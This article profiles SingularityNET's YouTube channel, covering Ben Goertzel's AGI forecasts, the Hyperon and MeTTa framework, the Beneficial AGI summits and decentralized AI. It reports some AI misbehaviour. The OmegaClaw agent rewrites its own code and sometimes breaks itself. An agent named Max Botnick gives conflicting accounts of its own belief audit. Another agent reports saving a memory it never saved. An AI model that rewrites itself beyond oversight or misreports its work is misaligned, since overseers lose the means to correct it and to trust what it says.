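# SingularityNET's YouTube channel: Ben Goertzel's AGI talks and the Beneficial AGI Summit sessions

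## What the channel shows and who it reaches

SingularityNET develops and promotes decentralized AI, meaning AI that runs on many owners' machines with no single party in control. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has led it since 2017, when it started as a marketplace for AI services on a blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers). SingularityNET's YouTube channel carries his talks, updates on the software his teams write, question-and-answer sessions for the community and for holders of its cryptocurrency token, and broadcasts of conferences, including the Beneficial AGI Summit. Three claims recur in this material: that artificial general intelligence is near but will not come from language models alone, that people can and should build it without a central owner, and that the arguments that it will kill everyone are wrong.

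### Goertzel and his organizations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad, adaptable ability at about the human level. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's edited book *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer, 2007) helped spread the term. The London Futurists podcast episode *Creating Benevolent Decentralized AGI, with Ben Goertzel* introduces Goertzel as the man who popularized the term, while the AI-Curious podcast credits him with coining it.

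People can still disagree about when a system has met the definition. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of his company's GPT-6 Astra model that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) objected that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Goertzel leads the AGI Society, so it is not neutral, but the objection still holds. It also applies to his own forecasts, because calling AGI "near" means little until the forecaster says what would count as AGI.

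Three other terms come up often on the channel. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and is the core of systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be AI far more capable than any human. Beneficial general intelligence (BGI) is Goertzel's name for AGI that benefits humans and other sentient beings, and the summits use the same initials in their short names, BGI-24 and BGI-25.

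Goertzel holds several posts at once. TWIML AI's *Ben Goertzel*, a podcast guest biography, lists him as leader of the SingularityNET Foundation, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society, a nonprofit that runs an annual research conference. OpenCog is the open-source project behind Hyperon, the AGI framework his teams are building. He also chairs Humanity+, a futurist nonprofit, and as chief scientist of Hanson Robotics he led the software team for the humanoid robot Sophia. DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* also links him to the company TrueAGI and identifies him as chief executive of the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), a group of blockchain projects with a shared token.

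These organizations are hard to tell apart in practice. The brochure for the AGI Society's *The 19th Annual World Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) gives a SingularityNET email address as its contact. But the conference has a standing of its own, because the brochure also lists Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and François Chollet as past speakers, and these prominent AI researchers have no stake in Goertzel's projects.

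CoinMarketCap describes SingularityNET as a platform where anyone can create, share and sell AI services. The platform had its own token, AGIX, which the ASI Alliance set out to merge into its shared token. SingularityNET also states a broader mission in the text it attaches to its videos, reproduced by Lifeboat Foundation (2025). It wants to create an AGI that is independent of any central entity, open to anyone, and not limited to the narrow aims of one corporation or country.

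### Lectures, token sessions and conferences

The most demanding material on the channel is *General Theory of General Intelligence*, a ten-part lecture series of about seven hours that Goertzel streamed around 2021. It shares its title with a 2021 paper of his. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel — Approaches Towards a General Theory of General AI*, the paper reviews several decades of work, from philosophy of mind through formal definitions of intelligence to a design for an AGI system.

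The lectures follow roughly that path. After an introduction, Goertzel covers "patternist" philosophy, the view that a mind consists of patterns rather than any particular material, and then the basic categories of experience and logic that he builds on. The fourth part is about how to quantify general intelligence, and the fifth is about universal AI algorithms. Parts six and seven, each over an hour long, move from maximally general intelligence to human-like intelligence and the built-in assumptions ("priors") it needs. Goertzel doesn't get to Hyperon until part eight. The series ends with consciousness and the ethics of a developing AGI. The lectures are at the level of a graduate seminar and make no obvious concession to casual viewers.

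The *Media* page of Goertzel's website lists lectures five, six and seven alongside his keynote at a 2021 industry event, a clip about a healthcare robot named Grace, and the news that SingularityNET had won an "AI application of the year" award in Dubai.

In August 2022 the channel offered its subscribers the same mixture of token news and AGI research. SingularityNET (2022) announced a live YouTube session for August 3, in which Goertzel and the chief operating officer, Janet Adams, would take the community's questions about the 2021 financial report, which covered the organization's income and the performance of its token. On August 19 the AGI Society's four-day conference, AGI-22, opened in Seattle, and the channel streamed it free. One keynote speaker, Nelson Niu, presented polynomial functors, a tool from abstract mathematics, as models of interaction. Researchers gave short talks on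 their papers, and viewers could put questions to the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach.

The channel became more promotional in the spring of 2023. SingularityNET (2023) advertised a stream of its Decentralized Governance Summit, where Goertzel gave a keynote, and then an April 24 session on Zarqa, a venture to build language models that combine neural networks with explicit logic. The announcement lists positions for three of the panelists, all of whom held senior jobs at SingularityNET. On May 25 Goertzel and Adams joined the team of Cogito, an affiliated project for digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. Cogito's own token was due to launch eight days later, and SingularityNET's announcements during those days linked to a step-by-step guide to taking part in the sale. The channel returned its focus to engineering in May 2024 with sessions on Hyperon.

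Some videos combine research discussion with publicity. In a March 2025 conversation lasting nearly an hour, Goertzel, the writer Howard Bloom and SingularityNET's Mihaela Ulieru discuss the "global brain", self-organization in nature and whether compassion might emerge in machines. The video's description, as Lifeboat Foundation reproduces it, opens with an invitation to register for the next summit and ends with SingularityNET's mission statement and links to about a dozen of its other pages.

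SingularityNET's statements about progress and timing can affect the price of a token that some viewers own, which gives the speakers a reason to sound hopeful. A university group that says its architecture is close to a breakthrough mainly puts its reputation at stake. This doesn't make the lectures worse, but the channel's technical claims need outside support from published results or independent tests.

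### The two summits

The Beneficial AGI Summit is the channel's most outward-looking series. The first summit took place at the Hilton in Panama City. According to the Beneficial AGI Summit's *Agenda*, two days of talks on February 27 and 28, 2024 preceded a two-day "unconference", where participants set the topics. The program included keynotes, panels, working groups and a "fishbowl" discussion, as well as yoga, tai chi and a closing party with a band that has a robot singer. Goertzel also led an exercise in imagining life after a benign superintelligence.

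Several headline speakers came from outside Goertzel's companies. The investor George Gilder gave the opening keynote. Anders Sandberg of Oxford argued that even well-aligned AI could leave human autonomy with no function in society. The economist Robin Hanson spoke on the economics of the singularity, and the novelist David Brin proposed giving every AI "a soul". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence, sat on the panel about risks and benefits.

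The technical panels drew on a much narrower group. Goertzel moderated the one on software and hardware for beneficial AGI. Of its five members, two worked for SingularityNET, one ran a chip company that partnered with it, and one was David Hanson, whose robotics firm had employed Goertzel as chief scientist. Only Joscha Bach, then at Liquid AI, came from elsewhere. The panel on decentralized technology had a similar makeup. One of its members, Toufi Saliba of HyperCycle, also gave a keynote, and his company paid for the closing party. Viewers hear real disagreement about whether AGI will be safe, but much less about whether Hyperon and a blockchain are the right way to build it.

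SingularityNET first announced the second Beneficial AGI Summit for May 26–28, 2025, then moved it to October 21–23. It took place at the Swissôtel The Bosphorus in Istanbul. The summit's *BGI 25* page advertised free streaming of the main sessions and listed keynote speakers including Natasha Vita-More of Humanity+, the biotechnology writer Gregory Stock, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Trent McConaghy, co-founder of the blockchain project Ocean Protocol. Jerome Glenn, who heads the futures-research group The Millennium Project, came to report on United Nations discussions of AGI governance.

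Mindplex, a magazine in SingularityNET's own network of projects, published *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), an account by a writer who followed the event online. It confirms that the channel streamed the summit live and that the recordings stayed up afterwards. The writer says he closely watched only the sessions that interested him and that he shares much of Goertzel's optimism, so his piece is a better guide to the program than to the quality of the arguments.

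Goertzel opened the first day with a survey of the field and introduced BGI Nexus, a community program that funds projects meant to steer AGI ethically. The futurist José Luis Cordeiro then showed robot videos and predicted human immortality by 2045. On the second day, Yampolskiy spoke by video link, and a panel then compared biological life extension with mind uploading. Vita-More and Stock spent most of the third day discussing how people will change as they live with AI. Ulieru also moderated a debate between advocates of speed and advocates of caution about AGI, though Goertzel remarked that neither of the two cautious speakers was really a "doomer".

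There is no sign of a 2026 Beneficial AGI Summit, but the AGI Society scheduled the summit's sister event, the nineteenth AGI Conference, for July 27–31, 2026. The program included a researcher from SingularityNET.

### Audience

Published accounts of the channel include no dated counts of its subscribers, videos or total views, so its reach can only be estimated indirectly.

The Beneficial AGI Summit organizers often say that the 2024 summit drew over 1,100 participants from 22 countries. An earlier version of their 2025 site gave more detail, reporting 1,149 registered attendees for Panama, of whom 175 came in person and 970 took part online. (Those two add up to 1,145.) The 22 countries refer only to the 175 people who attended in person, though the shorter claim implies they cover everyone. Registration is also a loose measure of audience, since it counts people who signed up whether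 or not they watched and leaves out anyone who found a recording on YouTube later. The figures do show that the summit could bring a mid-sized conference crowd to Panama and interest several times as many people online.

The only number for Istanbul comes from the event listing, SingularityNET's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*, which marks 228 people as "went". The listing does not separate people in the hotel from people online, and nobody needed to register there to watch a public stream, so the gap between 228 and 1,149 does not establish that interest collapsed. In-person attendance grew if most of the 228 were in the room and shrank if most were online.

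The only play count for one of the channel's own videos comes from a mirror site, where a copy of part seven of *General Theory of General Intelligence* showed about 3,100 plays in 2024, three years after the stream. That is a respectable audience for a seventy-minute talk on the priors of human-like minds, but a tiny one by YouTube's standards. It cannot represent the whole channel, because the seventh lecture in a series of ten is unlikely to be among the most watched videos.

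LFP Library's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), a catalog of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, lists 561,000 views for Goertzel's June 2020 appearance, roughly 180 times the count for the lecture. This comparison somewhat overstates the podcast's reach, because a general interview is easier to watch than a technical lecture, many viewers watch for Fridman rather than his guest, and a view may last only thirty seconds. Even so, more people have probably encountered Goertzel's ideas through other hosts than through SingularityNET's own uploads. A popular video on the channel could narrow the gap, but no view count is available to show that one did.

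Those hosts vary widely. *100 Best Ben Goertzel Videos*, a March 2024 list of several hundred titles, includes philosophy podcasts, a United Nations agency's AI summit, and debates with Bach and Hanson. It also includes many cryptocurrency shows, some with AGIX price predictions in their titles, and a few videos hostile to Goertzel and the token. The list has no view counts, so it doesn't show how many people watched. It does suggest that the outside audience, like the channel's own, is divided between people who come for AGI and people who come for the token.

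Outside hosts can also press Goertzel harder than his own staff would. In *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, the podcaster Liron Shapira, who thinks AI is likely to end in catastrophe, questioned him for two hours about his timeline for AGI, his case against doom and the economics of the ASI token.

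## The claim that AGI is near but needs more than language models

Goertzel predicts that AGI will probably arrive around 2029 and that a language model won't get there without a good deal of other machinery. He usually presents these predictions together, but either could be right without the other.

### The case for 2029

In the 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast titled *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said he takes his 2029 date for AGI from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* extrapolated the growth of computing power. Kurzweil calculated that by 2029 a desktop computer or a server in a rack would have roughly the capability of a human brain, and he expected software to catch up. Goertzel accepts this but allows a few years either way, from about 2027 to 2032. Kurzweil put the singularity, when a laptop would outthink the whole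 human species, in 2045, but Goertzel thinks an AGI that can rewrite its own code would be significantly superhuman within six to twelve months.

The argument's hardware forecast extends a measured trend, but its software forecast is closer to a hunch. Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known that people would put in just the right amount of effort. Goertzel answered that the historical data already reflected how people invest, since they put large sums into a technology only once it has proved itself. That explains why the trend in chips might continue, but not why somebody would find the right software soon after the chips are fast enough.

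Goertzel also told Shapira that the forecast is compatible with reaching AGI either by scaling up LLMs or by combining them with other methods. So if AGI arrives in 2029, that alone won't show his architecture was right. If it arrives through LLMs with a few additions, Kurzweil will have been right and Goertzel's second prediction wrong.

### What he thinks language models lack

On the same podcast Goertzel listed what LLMs do badly. They don't check their reasoning against observed reality, which he thinks is partly why they make things up. They are poor at remembering past events, storing facts over the long term and keeping track of a long task. He also considers them derivative because they recombine their training data shallowly.

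Goertzel's deepest objection to language models is that they don't keep learning while in use. Developers train a model, freeze its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and use the frozen model until the next version is ready, whereas a brain keeps changing as it thinks. Continuing to train the model during use doesn't solve this, because neural networks tend to suffer "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old. Goertzel blames backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights. His team is developing software called FabricPC to scale up an alternative, predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts itself to reduce its own prediction errors.

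Goertzel doesn't dismiss LLMs, though. He places himself between critics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who thinks LLMs lead away from AGI, and people who think that scale plus a few extras will be enough. For Goertzel, an LLM is a "knowledge oracle" that a larger system can consult. According to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*, in August 2025 he called GPT-5 Pro "a remarkable technical achievement" and found it useful for research papers, but didn't consider it AGI.

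### How Hyperon works

Hyperon is the larger system Goertzel has in mind. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a nearly complete rewrite of OpenCog, whose code dates from 2008 and ran much more slowly than modern neural-network software.

Its central component is the Atomspace, a shared graph that stores knowledge. Each link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. This lets the Atomspace hold statements about statements, such as "Anna doubts that the bridge is safe".

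MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, works on this store by matching patterns. If the Atomspace contains `(Sophia is a robot)` and `(Tom is a cat)`, the query `($x is a robot)` matches the first entry, with Sophia filling the blank `$x`. Stored entries can have blanks too. From `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` and a query about Socrates, MeTTa derives that Socrates is mortal.

MeTTa can also apply rules backwards. In one of the 2023 examples, anything that croaks and eats flies is a frog, and frogs are green. Given a query for something green, MeTTa works back through these rules to Fritz, the only entry in the store that croaks and eats flies.

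A MeTTa program is a set of entries in the Atomspace. The language has commands for adding and removing entries, so a program can rewrite its own code while it runs. This feature matters most for Goertzel's hopes of a self-improving AI.

Most knowledge is uncertain, so Hyperon also includes Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Each statement in PLN has a *strength*, the estimated probability that it is true, and a *confidence*, which reflects how much evidence supports that estimate. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard rule for getting from "A implies B" and "B implies C" to "A implies C":

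s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

For example, suppose 80% of the laptops in an office (A) belong to the company (B), and 90% of company devices are encrypted (C). Of all the devices in the office, 30% belong to the company and 40% are encrypted. What share of the laptops are encrypted?

Company laptops contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For the remaining 20% of laptops, the rule uses the encryption rate among private devices. Encrypted company devices make up 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of all devices, so encrypted private devices make up 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13. Since 70% of devices are private, their encryption rate is 0.13 / 0.7, or about 0.186. Private laptops therefore add 0.2 × 0.186, or about 0.037, and the total is about 0.76.

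This result assumes that once you know who owns a device, learning that it is a laptop doesn't change the probability that it has encryption. If people encrypt their own laptops more often than their own phones, 0.76 is too low. Goertzel admits that the assumption is crude and gives an alternative formula that represents concepts as round regions in a space of features. With these numbers, it yields 0.72.

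Small errors like this matter more in long arguments. In the simplest case, PLN multiplies the confidences of the premises, so two premises at 0.9 give a conclusion at 0.81, and a chain that draws on ten such premises gives a confidence of about 0.35. The system also has to choose its next step from a vast number of possible ones. This is called "inference control", and Goertzel and colleagues consider it the biggest challenge for PLN and every other logical reasoning system. They propose to let Hyperon solve easy problems, look for sequences of steps that worked, and reuse those on slightly harder problems. They say this needs a lot of scale to succeed.

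The other methods use the same store. Evolutionary learning generates candidate programs, keeps those that best meet some criterion and varies them to produce new ones. An attention system assigns importance to entries as if it were money, and the entries above a threshold serve as working memory. A MeTTa program can query neural networks, including LLMs, much as it would search the graph.

Goertzel's reason for combining them is what he calls "cognitive synergy", in which a method that gets stuck can hand its unfinished work to another. For example, if a chain of logic stalls, program learning can search the data for new patterns in the concepts involved. Under the 2023 plan for a physics problem, an LLM would handle the everyday language, PLN the reasoning and an algebra program the calculation. LLM developers have since built similar systems with code interpreters and proof checkers, but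 they kept the LLM at the center.

### What his teams have delivered

Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that it was unfair to compare existing LLMs with Hyperon, which was still largely hypothetical. By then they had a working MeTTa interpreter, early reasoning experiments and a prototype of a distributed Atomspace that held 300 million entries on five servers. They expected the decentralized tools around Hyperon to reach full production over 2023–25.

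Hyperon's first alpha release, Alpha 1, came out in November 2025 at Web Summit in Lisbon. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, Goertzel said that the Atomspace and MeTTa were now "extremely fast and scalable" but that there was still work to do. The announcement contains no speed measurements or test results. Alpha 1 is a toolkit for developers, so its release is little evidence of how intelligent a system built with it would be.

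OmegaClaw followed in 2026 and is the first product of the Hyperon project that ordinary people can chat with. It is modeled on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an LLM in a loop and lets it act on a computer and the internet. In *DeAI After Mythos*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as roughly OpenClaw with better security, reasoning and memory. SingularityNET researcher Patrick Hammer wrote the first version. The control loop takes about 200 lines of MeTTa, and the agent has a working memory, a long-term memory and the Atomspace, according to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from ASI Alliance member Fetch.ai.

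The agent can change its own code during a conversation. Goertzel told Shapira that it occasionally modified itself into a state where it no longer worked, or misunderstood a request and did the wrong thing. At first it made these changes directly to the running system. The team then had it copy itself and try out changes on the copy, a sensible safeguard against changes that break the agent. Whether an agent's goals stay stable as it rewrites itself is a harder question, which belongs to the debate about doom.

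Goertzel also said that OmegaClaw was the first system in his AGI career to show far more capability than he thought he had put in. He added that the gains don't necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that ChatGPT didn't top the benchmarks when it came out either. But hundreds of millions of people could try ChatGPT and judge for themselves, while the main evidence for OmegaClaw so far is its builders' impressions.

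Goertzel gives the most detailed example in *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, an essay about an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick. He used several LLMs to write a mathematical paper on honesty in intelligent systems and gave it to the agent. Max Botnick objected that an agent can't correct false beliefs about itself that it can't detect, and cited an earlier audit of its own beliefs. Goertzel agreed and had the LLMs revise the paper. He considers the exchange a case of a machine connecting abstract mathematics to observations of its own behavior.

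The details are less convincing. The essay's subtitle describes the agent as reprogramming itself, but according to the reply that Goertzel quotes, the new honesty checks were tested components that weren't part of its running loop. The agent's account of the audit also changes, which suggests that it didn't remember the audit accurately. In one message, it said a colleague's challenge exposed five inflated beliefs out of seven, but in a later one it said the same colleague caught two out of seven. The agent used the second figure to estimate a quantity in Goertzel's theorem, and Goertzel repeats the estimate without mentioning the mismatch.

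It is also hard to tell which part of OmegaClaw is responsible for its performance, because an ordinary LLM produces its dialogue. The obvious experiment is to run the same LLM on the same tasks with and without the Atomspace. Goertzel's team may do something similar. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he describes a plan from the summer of 2026 for a supervised self-improvement loop, in which the team would score groups of OmegaClaw agents on several metrics. He also says the agent still lacks sophisticated inference control, which he and his colleagues had named as PLN's biggest problem three years earlier.

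### His forecasts and their record

Goertzel has been forecasting AGI for about two decades.

| When and where | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks around 2007 | Human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try" | No AGI by 2017 |
| Panama summit, 2024 | An early AGI prototype by 2025 | Hyperon Alpha 1 in November 2025, OmegaClaw in 2026 |
| Istanbul summit, 2025 | AGI in 2 to 15 years, so between 2027 and 2040 | Open |
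| Shapira's podcast, 2026 | AGI in 2029, or roughly 2027 to 2032 | Open |

The wording of the 2007 forecast comes from Goertzel's own recollection of his talk titles. He told Shapira that the forecast didn't fail, because humanity didn't really try, and Shapira gave him a point for this. Spending on AGI was tiny back then, but a forecast with such a condition is very hard to prove wrong. Goertzel dates the serious effort to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. By that dating, the condition is now met and the forecast's ten years end in 2032, the late end of his current range. Most of that effort, however, has gone into LLMs.

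Whether the Panama forecast came true depends on what "early prototype" means. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel calls Max both "an early-stage AGI" and "definitely not human-level AGI yet". The forecast came true a few months late if Max counts as an early-stage AGI, but nothing he has released comes close to fulfilling it under the usual meaning of AGI.

Goertzel's forecasts for 2027 and later look better. Many people thought 2029 was absurdly early for AGI when Kurzweil proposed it, but it no longer looks that way. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Goertzel wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that AGI researchers had always known the technology would one day get close enough to human-level generality to alarm the wider public, and that this had now happened.

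### The evidence from late 2026

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues made the testable claims that LLMs "fail badly at purely formal reasoning" and have difficulty with the long chains of reasoning behind groundbreaking theorems. One of their examples was a number theory problem that a good student could solve but GPT-4 couldn't. They warned that what LLMs could and couldn't do was changing.

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems, which an internal version of Astra had found. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI described the problems as having "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and each cost under $2,000 to solve. He notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that the proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs automatically, but that a mathematician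 still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Anthropic's Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), this took a day and a half and about 60 subagents. The 2023 claim about formal reasoning is now false as a description of what systems built around LLMs can do.

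Goertzel's point about creativity is harder to settle. The August 2026 LessWrong post *creative math research by ai as the latest sign of the end* discusses the view that AI's results so far were only very sophisticated recombinations of known ideas. Its author suspects that this view may be a comforting story, but allows that the distinction between recombination and creativity could be real. Much human mathematics also recombines known ideas, so critics who make this charge need to set a standard for creativity before the next result comes in. Goertzel also complains that the leading companies don't care about creativity because it makes no money, which fits poorly with their decision to work on open problems in pure mathematics.

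His doubts about long tasks are also less convincing now. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put that length at about an hour for the best model and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. Claude's day and a half on the Riemann-related bound isn't directly comparable, because it counts machine time, but a system that regularly lost track of its work could hardly have coordinated 60 subagents for that long. METR's tasks mostly involve software, though, and neither METR's work nor Claude's run tests whether a model keeps learning on the job for months.

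The AGI Society's September 2026 report assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The report stresses that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. It also warns against crediting one system with another's abilities. For example, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only formalized and verified it.

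The most revealing result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* is how much Astra's score depended on memory. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, leaving it to work out the goal and how the environment behaves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

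This supports Goertzel's view that memory is a serious bottleneck. But it weakens the case for his remedy, because preserving what the model had already worked out was enough, without putting a new cognitive architecture around it.

Goertzel gave Shapira most of his reply to all of this before Astra came out. He said modern AI products already combine LLMs with external memory, code interpreters and proof checkers, which provide the grounding that an LLM lacks. He cited the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has some 600,000 lines of what he called "neural-symbolic hackery" around the model. Gary Marcus responded to Astra similarly. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as finding it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and manipulates symbolic models of the world.

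The reply is accurate, but it makes the claim harder to test. If "language models alone" means a bare text predictor with no tools or memory, then hardly anyone is trying to build AGI that way, and no success by OpenAI or Anthropic could count against Goertzel, because he could credit every advance to the added parts. The more interesting claim is that AGI needs something like Hyperon, with explicit symbolic knowledge at the center and the LLM in a supporting role. The evidence from 2026 counts against that, since the strongest systems keep the LLM at the center and are still improving quickly.

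Goertzel made one claim that people can check when he told Shapira that no one will reach AGI by training a model, freezing it and using it until the next upgrade. If a system with frozen weights reached AGI, he would be wrong, however many tools it used. The AGI Society's report includes one possible standard, from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage: ten very different tasks, with success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. Goertzel would have to accept that or another threshold in advance. In a 2023 talk that he and colleagues quote, he said he had come to think a crisp definition of general intelligence isn't necessary.

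## The claim that AGI should have no central owner

Whichever design reaches AGI first, the owners of the computers it runs on will have a large say in what it does. Goertzel wants that ownership spread among a great many people around the world. He told Shapira that he has held this view since the web appeared, when he became convinced that parts of an AI could run on different machines and coordinate with nobody in charge. On London Futurists he said AGI should develop more like Linux or the internet than like Windows.

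### How the system would work

Suppose a company pays $500 a month for an AI research assistant, a price Goertzel used as an example with Shapira. When the assistant needs to check a theorem and run a large simulation, it hires an agent for each job. Both agents run on other people's machines and may hire further agents. The company pays in dollars, which the system converts to the ASI Alliance's token, and the agents pay one another in tokens. People earn tokens for supplying computing power. Goertzel wants the network to use phones and laptops as well as server farms.

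Strangers who trade like this need a shared record that none of them can secretly change. ASI:Chain, the alliance's planned blockchain, would keep that record. An ordinary blockchain adds blocks of transactions in a single line, but ASI:Chain uses a "blockDAG", in which blocks can branch and rejoin, so many machines can add them at once. It also divides into sections called shards, each of which can have its own rule for agreeing on what happened. A press release on DL News gives the example of one rule for high-frequency trading and another for a network in a region with unreliable internet.

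Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out agreements automatically. Most do little more than update balances. ASI:Chain's main contract language would be a version of MeTTa, the language of Goertzel's Hyperon framework, so a contract could search a store of knowledge, explore several options and commit to one. For example, it might compare agents' past work before choosing which to hire.

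Goertzel told DL News that developers would also be able to verify what a contract does before they deploy it. That would be useful, but it would cover only the contract. Developers could prove that a payment goes out under the right conditions without knowing what the agent receiving it will do next.

### What runs today

Some of the surrounding services already work. ASI:Cloud, which rents out computing power, has left its test phase, according to The Defiant's *ASI:Cloud exits beta and starts delivering enterprise grade AI workloads*. Fetch.ai runs Agentverse, a registry of AI agents.

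Fetch.ai has advertised 2.7 to 3 million agents. But Hayes's *Beyond the Token Merger* cites an independent audit from early 2026 that found just over 36,000 active ones, little more than 1% of the advertised number. The auditors, Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha, also listed 62 missing capabilities, including some in security and memory. Forkast, which published Hayes's article, calls its reporters "minds", so a machine may have written it. The network still processed over 34 million transactions in 2025, so people or their programs are using it.

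ASI:Chain is still being tested. In November 2025, the alliance opened DevNet, a network where developers can create accounts, move test assets and try out contracts. The alliance's forum post *What’s the timeline from DevNet to TestNet and Mainnet?* describes the later stages. TestNet adds connections to other blockchains and staking, which means locking up tokens to help run the chain. Mainnet is the full public launch.

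After DevNet opened, Goertzel told UX Magazine that TestNet would follow early the next year. An undated roadmap on the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* page lists the white paper and the full system for reaching agreement as "in progress". At the end of July, Hayes said the chain was still in DevNet. Goertzel told Shapira that it would launch around the end of 2026, and BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026) gave a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027.

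CoinMarketCap's AI-written *Latest Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) News Update* (2026) lists no firm launch date for ASI:Chain as of November 16. The newest work it lists is a better wallet with a bridge for test networks, and a fix for an agent that could report saving a memory when it hadn't. ASI:Chain therefore has yet to handle large sums of real money while people try to steal them, as a public blockchain must.

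### The alliance and OpenBGI

Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed the ASI Alliance in March 2024. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* explains that they created no new token. Holders of SingularityNET's AGIX and Ocean's OCEAN could convert their tokens to Fetch.ai's FET. The alliance renamed FET to ASI, though most exchanges still list it as FET. Goertzel joked to Shapira that "hype goes faster than technology", since a token called ASI is easier to build than an actual ASI.

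FXStreet reported that the computing company CUDOS joined later in 2024, after the alliance put the merger to a community vote. Ocean left in October 2025, saying publicly that it wanted control of its own funding and token policy. According to Hayes, Ocean also said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens from a treasury that Ocean considered independent, and that the alliance's governance was slow and favored show over products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists the three current members as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS.

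Losing Ocean, a founder, within two years reflects poorly on shared governance. But Ocean could leave when it wanted to, and a decentralized system ought to allow that.

In 2026 Goertzel announced another organization, OpenBGI. His essay *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* divides it into a foundation, which would hold the open-source code and protect the mission, and a company called OpenBGI Labs, which would sell applications in areas such as medicine and robotics. SingularityNET would supply the decentralized infrastructure, and Goertzel expects OpenBGI to be its biggest user.

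Goertzel told Shapira that OpenBGI has the setup OpenAI should have had. In the essay, he describes OpenAI after its 2019 change as a commercial company attached to a nonprofit with "no money and no teeth". OpenAI, however, states in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has always controlled the business. Both organizations pair a nonprofit with a company, so the difference between them will depend on the legal agreements. Goertzel calls the foundation's control "irrevocable", but he told Shapira that he and his colleagues were still working out the terms.

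### Why Goertzel thinks decentralization is safer

He makes the safety case in pieces, on Shapira's podcast and in his essays. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. The most dangerous period lies between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence.
2. In that period, a few governments or firms could use AGI to dominate everyone else.
3. If thousands or millions of people help to build and govern an AGI, it is less likely to have a narrow, harmful goal.
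4. Anyone can inspect open code, which makes it easier to find and fix faults.
5. No benevolent world government is going to take charge of AGI in the next few years.
6. So spreading AGI widely is less dangerous than leaving it with a few owners.

Goertzel worries most about the time between AGI and ASI because the systems will be powerful while people can still use them for their own goals. He described to Shapira a hypothetical "Trump AI" and "Xi Jinping AI", each under pressure to rewrite itself faster than the other. He thinks a sensible AGI would be careful about rewriting itself, as a person would be about altering their own brain, but in an arms race this caution would be a disadvantage. This part of the argument is strong because it doesn't require the machines to be malicious, only that governments and companies use AGI to compete as they already use other technologies.

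He also fears mass unemployment during this period. In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he writes that automation may destroy jobs faster than new ones appear, and that many countries won't be able to afford a basic income. He expects terrorism and "fascist crackdowns" to follow, and thinks an AGI developed in such a world is much more likely to turn out badly.

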